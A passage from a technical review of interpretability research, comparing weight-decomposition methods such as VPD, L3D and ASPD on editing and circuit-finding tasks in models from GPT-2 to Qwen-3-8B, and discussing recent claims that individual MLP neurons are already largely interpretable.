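| LoRA with 947 examples | LoRA better | LoRA better |

The hand edit therefore beats LoRA only when training examples are scarce, and only on text unlike those examples. Even this comparison depends on the decomposition, because the chosen subcomponent determined which tokens counted as emoticons. The results don't cover emoticons it misses. VPD had also already processed billions of tokens of text to find that subcomponent.

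Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted almost entirely to them. They also think a better edit is possible, since layer 3 still processes the new signal before it reaches the output and may cause some of the side effects. The edit discards the subcomponent's original write direction, so it mainly confirms that the read direction detects emoticons and doesn't test whether VPD correctly identified what the subcomponent does after detecting them.

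### Suppressing German with one number

A later experiment changed a subcomponent's strength but not its two directions. In *Exploration: fine-tuning with parameter decomposition* (2026), Bushnaq tried to destroy the same model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. The first version trained separate scale factors for 16 subcomponents related to German. This worked, but it often damaged the model's French, Spanish and Italian too. Most of the 16 had automatically generated labels about foreign languages in general, so Bushnaq then scaled only the subcomponent whose label mentioned German alone, which was in the layer 3 value matrix.

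Training this single scale factor on about four German tokens raised the loss on German to the level of random guessing, with little damage to English. LoRA needed 32 German tokens to do the same. The most effective solution gave the subcomponent a negative scale, which reversed its effect instead of removing it.

The edit barely affected French and Spanish, although the training objective protected only English. LoRA often ruined both, even when Bushnaq restricted it to the same value matrix, so the advantage came from editing that particular subcomponent and not just the right matrix. Italian still got worse, apparently because the subcomponent was less specific to German than its label implies.

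Bushnaq notes that comparing token counts is "in a sense" cheating, because VPD had already processed plenty of German. The preserved French and Spanish are better evidence that the labels can help predict what an edit will do. A reader asked whether a sparse autoencoder would have worked as well. Bushnaq had not tested this and was unsure what the closest equivalent edit would be, since an autoencoder's directions are not part of the weights.

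### Why an attribution graph is not yet an explanation

Goodfire describes an attribution graph as a rough approximation of how strongly subcomponents interact. The graph gives one number for each connection on one prompt. To predict the output on a different prompt, or after an edit, a researcher also needs the function that turns the earlier activations into the later ones.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, which acts as an AND for binary inputs, and both $a$ and $b$ are 1. The gradient with respect to each input is 1, so both attributions are 1. A neuron that adds its inputs has the same attributions. But if $b$ becomes 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. Two different computations can therefore have the same attribution graph, even when the gradients are exactly right. In practice, the gradients can also be misleading, as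 they are in the saturated attention heads described earlier.

The missing functions should be easy to work out for the query, key and value matrices and for the first matrix of an MLP, because their inputs are sums of earlier outputs, apart from a normalisation step. The MLP neurons and attention heads are harder, because many subcomponents can combine nonlinearly in them. Bushnaq and colleagues expect these combinations to be simpler than one would guess from the number of neurons, since unrelated circuits that interacted strongly would give wrong results.

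The measurements of shared neurons that raised doubts about layer 1 partly support this for the layer 0 MLP. Most pairs of subcomponents there overlap very little. Many of the strong overlaps are between subcomponents of the same component, or involve a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything. However, the measure doesn't show how much an overlap affects the output.

For the princess sentence, the graph shows a route by which gender information reaches "lost". It does not give the rule by which the other subcomponents suppress competing words, the part of the computation missing from the six-part circuit.

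## Scaling to larger models and competing ways to split weights

The open language model Qwen-3-8B, fairly small by the standards of 2026, has about 120 times as many weights as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. VPD is harder at that size because it has to cover everything a model does, and because each matrix's decomposition is evaluated mainly by the model's final output, which may be dozens of layers away. Other researchers have tried splitting gradients instead of weights, decomposing only what one task uses, and training each matrix's pieces on that matrix's own output. Recent studies of neurons also raise the question of whether the MLPs of large models need splitting at all.

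### Splitting gradients instead of weights

A few months after APD appeared, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) proposed L3D in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. L3D looks for directions in parameter space along which a small change to the weights strongly affects the model's output on some inputs and barely affects it on others.

For each input $x$, L3D picks another input at random and uses the network's output on it as a reference. It measures the distance between the two outputs and calculates the gradient $g$ of that distance with respect to all the weights. A learned matrix $V_{\text{in}}$ turns $g$ into one number per direction. L3D keeps the largest of these numbers, sets the rest to zero (the step written as $\Lambda$ below), and rebuilds the gradient with a second matrix $V_{\text{out}}$, whose columns are the directions. Training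 minimises the relative error of the rebuilt gradient:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\lVert g-V_{\text{out}}\,\Lambda\,V_{\text{in}}\,g\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

The pentagon network shows why a few directions can be enough. If only the third feature is present, the ReLUs hold the other four outputs at zero, so only the third output can change. Its gradient is zero outside the third column of $W$, and in that column it points along the third arrow. Using a different reference output changes the gradient's size and sign, but the gradient stays along the same line. Five rank-one directions are therefore enough for all inputs that contain only one feature.

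L3D found these five directions, nearly parallel to the arrows, though Chrisman and colleagues had set the number of directions to five. The relative error was 19%, which they attribute to interference when several features are present. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the matching output, and moving them far enough switched that output off. Chrisman and colleagues also tested three harder toy networks, which introduced circuits that share weights, circuits of higher rank and a nonlinear task. They report nearly perfect recovery of the known circuits, along with preliminary results on a real transformer and an image network.

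L3D's directions do not have to add up to the network's weights, and a direction and its opposite are treated as equivalent. L3D therefore shows which changes to the weights would matter on an input, but not how the existing weights divide into parts. It also relies on gradients predicting the effects of larger changes well. In a saturated attention head, the gradient is close to zero, so L3D would have little gradient to reconstruct even if the head matters a lot.

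### Decomposing only what one task uses

A researcher who wants to understand one behaviour doesn't need a full decomposition. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey look only for the components that process chosen inputs, from a single prompt to a large subtask. One high-rank catch-all component handles all other data. VPD's delta component has to be unimportant on every input, whereas the catch-all only has to be unimportant on the chosen ones.

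The catch-all still has to reproduce the model's behaviour on everything outside the target, which should reduce the risk of inventing mechanisms that the model does not have. Christensen and Smith faced this risk when they decomposed GPT-2 using two sentences.

Vigouroux and Sharkey took a four-block transformer trained on the Pile and extracted a submodel that handles only CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. This required about 7% of the computation used for the model's published decomposition. At that rate, extracting submodels for fourteen such subtasks would require about as much computation as decomposing the whole model, so the method saves computation only for someone with a few specific questions. In a 12-block transformer, they deleted and rewrote memorised sequences with negligible side effects on other inputs.

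They also report that the recovered circuits are reproducible. This would be useful if it holds for large subtasks as well as for isolated prompts, because full VPD runs often divide the same weights differently. A targeted decomposition gives less information about what else a component does. For example, CSS uses a lot of brackets, so the CSS submodel could include a general mechanism for closing brackets, and the CSS text alone wouldn't show that the model also uses it for other languages.

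### Tying each piece to an activation feature

Cao and colleagues decompose whole matrices but use activations to decide how to split them. They argue that a matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and that the weights alone do not determine which decomposition matches the model's computation. In their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), each weight component belongs to one feature of the residual stream.

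Ideally, one would remove each component in turn, measure the effect on every feature, and train the components to affect only a few features each. With the 24,576 components and 24,576 features used for GPT-2 small, this would require measuring about 600 million component-feature pairs at every training step. ASPD avoids this by giving each component and its feature a shared switch.

An encoder, like that of a sparse autoencoder, reads the residual stream $r$ and turns on an average of 32 latents per token. Each active latent helps to rebuild $r$ and also switches on one rank-one weight component. If $s_c$ is 1 when latent $c$ is on and 0 otherwise, and $x$ is the activation vector entering the matrix $W$, the components produce

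$$\hat y=\sum_c s_c(r)\,u_c\,(v_c^\top x).$$

The loss has two main parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert Wx-\hat y\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert r-\hat r\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\hat r$ is the rebuilt residual stream. The first part is the local training signal, because it compares the components with the matrix's own output instead of the model's final predictions. The second makes the switches behave like activation features. BatchTopK fixes the number of active latents, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty.

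ASPD becomes a transcoder for a single matrix if the second part is dropped and the encoder uses the same vector as $v_c$. Cao and colleagues point this out and use this transcoder as one of their baselines.

Their components do not have to add up to $W$, although APD, SPD and VPD all require this at least approximately. ASPD's losses would therefore be lower for the incorrect five-piece version of the identity matrix described earlier, because it needs only one active component when a single feature is present. Random masks rule out this version in SPD, but ASPD has no equivalent test.

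ASPD's losses also don't prevent feature splitting. An auxiliary loss revives inactive components, so ASPD tends to use as many components as the researcher provides, whereas VPD leaves spare subcomponents unused. Cao and colleagues accept that VPD's ablation losses prevent splitting by design and might make components easier to edit independently, but they say it is unclear whether such modular components can be obtained in practice.

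### Results on models with up to eight billion parameters

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models: the first MLP matrix in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, the second MLP matrix in layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, and the attention output matrix in layer 17 of Qwen-3-8B. They trained each decomposition on two billion tokens. They also tested VPD with ASPD's local loss added.

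One test was the intruder test, where guessing scores 0.20. Another was an editing test, which used a separate sparse autoencoder trained on the matrix's output. The researchers picked one of the autoencoder's features, estimated which weight components affected it most, and subtracted between 1 and 50 of those components from the matrix. They then divided the target feature's share of the total change across all features by the share obtained from removing random components. A ratio of 1 means the chosen components were no better than random ones.

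| Method | Intruder, GPT-2 | Intruder, Gemma | Intruder, Qwen | Edit ratio, GPT-2 | Edit ratio, Gemma | Edit ratio, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Single-matrix transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| VPD with local loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

VPD's intruder score is close to chance on the two larger models, and its edits are no better than random. Its components also overlap heavily on Gemma. Cao and colleagues compared the sets of tokens that activate two components and found an average overlap of 0.44 for VPD and 0.03 for ASPD, where 1 means identical sets. This overlap partly explains VPD's intruder score, since the intruder passage comes from another component of the same decomposition and is hard to spot if both components respond to the same tokens.

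ASPD's lead is smaller than the edit ratios suggest. On Qwen, the target feature received 5.3% of the total change after an ASPD edit, 5.0% after a transcoder edit and 2.0% after a VPD edit. ASPD and the transcoder are almost level here, and their ratios differ mostly because random ASPD edits affected the target so little. For comparison, the autoencoder has around 32 active features per token, so an edit that changed all of them equally would give the target about 3%.

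In a third test, a language model judged whether each component responded to the same kind of text as the output feature it most affected. ASPD and the transcoder did clearly better than random pairings on all three models. VPD did clearly better than random on GPT-2 and slightly better on Qwen.

### How far the comparison counts against VPD

The three matrices differ in type, depth, and the size of the model they come from, so VPD's decline from GPT-2 to Qwen could come from the larger model, the switch to an attention matrix, or the greater depth.

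The team that built ASPD also ran VPD, which is hard to tune. They used the same loss coefficients on all three models. But Bushnaq and colleagues report that the coefficient on the importance penalty and the learning rates usually need the most adjustment. Cao and colleagues noticed that this penalty was often too weak or too strong. They tried adjusting it automatically during training, but VPD still did badly on the larger models. The original VPD run also used over six times as much text.

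Counting only importances above 0.1, as Bushnaq and colleagues did, raises VPD's intruder score on GPT-2 from 0.37 to 0.53, about level with the transcoder. This agrees with the original finding that VPD matches transcoders on a small model. The same threshold barely helps on Gemma (0.22) or Qwen (0.26). Also adding the local loss raises these scores to 0.38 and 0.34, above chance but still well below ASPD's.

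The measures also suit ASPD better. ASPD trains its switches as an activation dictionary, and two of the tests score its components by their effects on another activation dictionary trained in much the same way. None of the scores in the table measures how well a model predicts text when only the active components are running, or whether the inactive ones can be removed in any combination.

In an experiment in the paper's appendix, Cao and colleagues added these VPD requirements to the single-matrix transcoder one at a time. Requiring the components to add up to the matrix lowered its intruder score on Qwen from 0.60 to 0.36. Requiring the model's output to survive random removals lowered it to 0.22, the same as VPD's. On GPT-2, the score was 0.54 without either requirement, 0.45 after adding the first and 0.18 after adding the second. Much of ASPD's advantage may therefore come from leaving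 these requirements out.

However, removing the ablation losses from VPD did not solve the problem. The version with the local loss had only a slightly higher intruder score on Gemma and Qwen, and a lower one on GPT-2. VPD may have other problems at this scale, perhaps in how it learns importances. The experiments also can't show whether the conditions make components harder to interpret because the true mechanisms are less tidy or because the extra losses make training harder.

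No one has yet demonstrated a decomposition that is both interpretable and mechanistically faithful in a model with billions of parameters. VPD did poorly at that scale in the only comparison described here. ASPD scored well, but on less demanding measures.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

Cao and colleagues also trained ASPD on all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, with 6,144 components per matrix, or 442,368 in total. On average, about 2,300 components are active per token. The researchers then looked for a circuit that others had already mapped at the level of attention heads.

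The circuit handles sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others, called S-inhibition heads, use this information to steer later heads away from "John", and those heads copy the remaining name to the output.

To find connections between components in different layers, the researchers combined two factors. One is how strongly the first component writes, on average, when the second is active. The other is how well the direction that the first component writes, $u_1$, lines up with the direction that the second reads, $v_2$:

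$$\text{interaction}=\mathbb{E}\big[s_2\,s_1\,(v_1^\top x)\big]\;(u_1^\top v_2).$$

This score ranks likely connections across a whole dataset, while the attribution graphs that Bushnaq and colleagues drew describe a single prompt.

The components it picked out include one in layer 3 that responds to repeated names and one in layer 5 that belongs to an induction head. Both feed strongly into two components of an S-inhibition head in layer 8, which respond more to a name's second appearance than to its first. When the researchers subtracted one query component and one key component of that head from the weights, the head largely stopped attending to the repeated name. Their other evidence came from attribution estimates and separate tests of what individual components respond to.

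This is a better test of whether the pieces work together than the scores on single matrices. The deletion changes the real model, so the result doesn't depend on the ASPD components adding up to the weights. But the researchers knew in advance which heads to examine, and the deletion shows an effect on one attention pattern, not the whole circuit. Some components were also coarser than the known mechanism. In the induction head, for example, ASPD found a component for "token following a name" but not one for the token after "John".

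The same decomposition suggested how the MLP in layer 7 generalises. A component in its first matrix responds to text about NBC, ABC and Fox, and interacts most strongly with a component in its second matrix that is active on news in general.

### Making the weights themselves sparse

Yan and colleagues proposed sparse weight decomposition in August 2026. It looks for sparse representations of a trained model's parameters to extract circuits from them. Cao and colleagues count both it and singular value decomposition among methods whose results are hard to interpret.

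One can also avoid the problem by training a network with most of its weights at zero from the start, which makes its circuits small enough to trace from one neuron to the next. Because this approach produces a new network, it cannot show how existing networks such as Qwen or GPT-2 work. Pruning even a sparse network can also produce a convincing circuit that the network does not use, as the nonsense task showed earlier.

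### Neurons may be less mixed than they seemed

Much of the case for decomposing MLPs rests on the belief that their neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata challenged that belief in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. Cammarata works at Goodfire, as do several of the researchers behind VPD, and co-wrote the 2020 article that introduced superposition to explain mixed neurons.

The essay's main claim about language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and these two "poles" are counted separately in the audit. By its estimate, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to generalisation. For example, one neuron that began by detecting "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do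 it yourself", which does not contain the string "iy".

Better tools also resolve some cases. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an example of a neuron that responded to "pr" and, apparently at random, to web addresses encoded in Base64. The decoded addresses contained "pr" words.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how strong an activation must be to count, and on what counts as one job. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but thezvi warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable. They come from different models, which were judged by different standards. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. When Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons seemed to have one main meaning. Since the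 model had not changed, the increase reflects an unknown mix of better tools and looser criteria.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning and that several of its examples still look mixed.

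Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed the essay with more formal tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token uses only some of the MLP blocks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these blocks raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that dominated their effect on the model, though the researchers accept that some are mixed. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, which a second model could use to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Predicting a neuron's activation on each token was harder. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with predicted ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it.

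Anthropic's evidence concerns neurons' outputs. A neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed output vector and adds the result to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the token "John" more likely. It responds to prompts about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel, which seem unrelated but both have answers containing that name.

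They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts remained spread across neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them, though those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

Before either company's work, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and used the neurons to trace circuits.

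### What readable neurons would replace

Neurons already provide a decomposition of MLP weights. If $r_n$ is the direction that neuron $n$ reads and $w_n$ is the direction it writes, the two MLP matrices are

$$W_{\text{in}}=\sum_n e_n r_n^\top,\qquad W_{\text{out}}=\sum_n w_n e_n^\top ,$$

where $e_n$ has a 1 in place $n$ and zeros elsewhere. These rank-one pieces add up exactly to the weights, need no training, and are the same every time. VPD cannot match the last two properties. If most neurons have one describable role, researchers may not need a learned dictionary to find out what an MLP detects or writes.

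Braun and colleagues rejected splitting weights by neuron because too many neurons are active at once, and the new measurements don't fully resolve that objection. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of neuron activations. In the 67-million-weight model, the same share would be about 240 neurons per MLP for each token, while VPD needs an average of eight or nine subcomponents per matrix. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different models and allow different losses in performance, but a neuron-level account of one token would probably be much longer than VPD's. VPD could still be useful for grouping neurons that act together.

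The findings are harder to reconcile with the kind of network the packing theory describes. In the earlier example with three copies, each large neuron serves about 12 randomly assigned circuits and carries the full signal of whichever one is active. An audit of such a network would show that each neuron has many unrelated jobs and activates strongly for all of them. If real neurons mostly have one job or several related ones, trained networks either hold far fewer separate circuits than the theory permits or assign neurons to circuits by meaning. The first explanation fits Bushnaq and colleagues' component counts, which are far below the theoretical maximum.

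Knowing what each neuron means also does not explain the connections between them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the goal of reading weights like a program, explaining each connection in a way that holds in every context. But some connections are only interference, and clear labels for the neurons at both ends would not show which ones. In the Hindustan Times article, Nanda raises a related worry that a neuron with an innocent meaning could contribute to something dangerous when active together with another neuron.

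For their sparsity result, Tigges and colleagues removed all the weak activations together. Removing a carefully chosen subset might do much more damage, and VPD's adversary addresses this limitation.

Single neurons are already a serious alternative to parameter decomposition for detecting and changing behaviour. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text and to steer models. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered about as well as trained methods. Edits based on parameter decomposition, such as the one that suppressed German, should therefore be compared with the best single neuron as well as with LoRA.

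Neurons help least with attention, because all these studies define neurons as units inside MLPs, and an attention layer's query, key, value and output matrices have no equivalent units. VPD's clearest result in a language model, the pair of subcomponents that directs several heads to the previous token, comes from two of those matrices.
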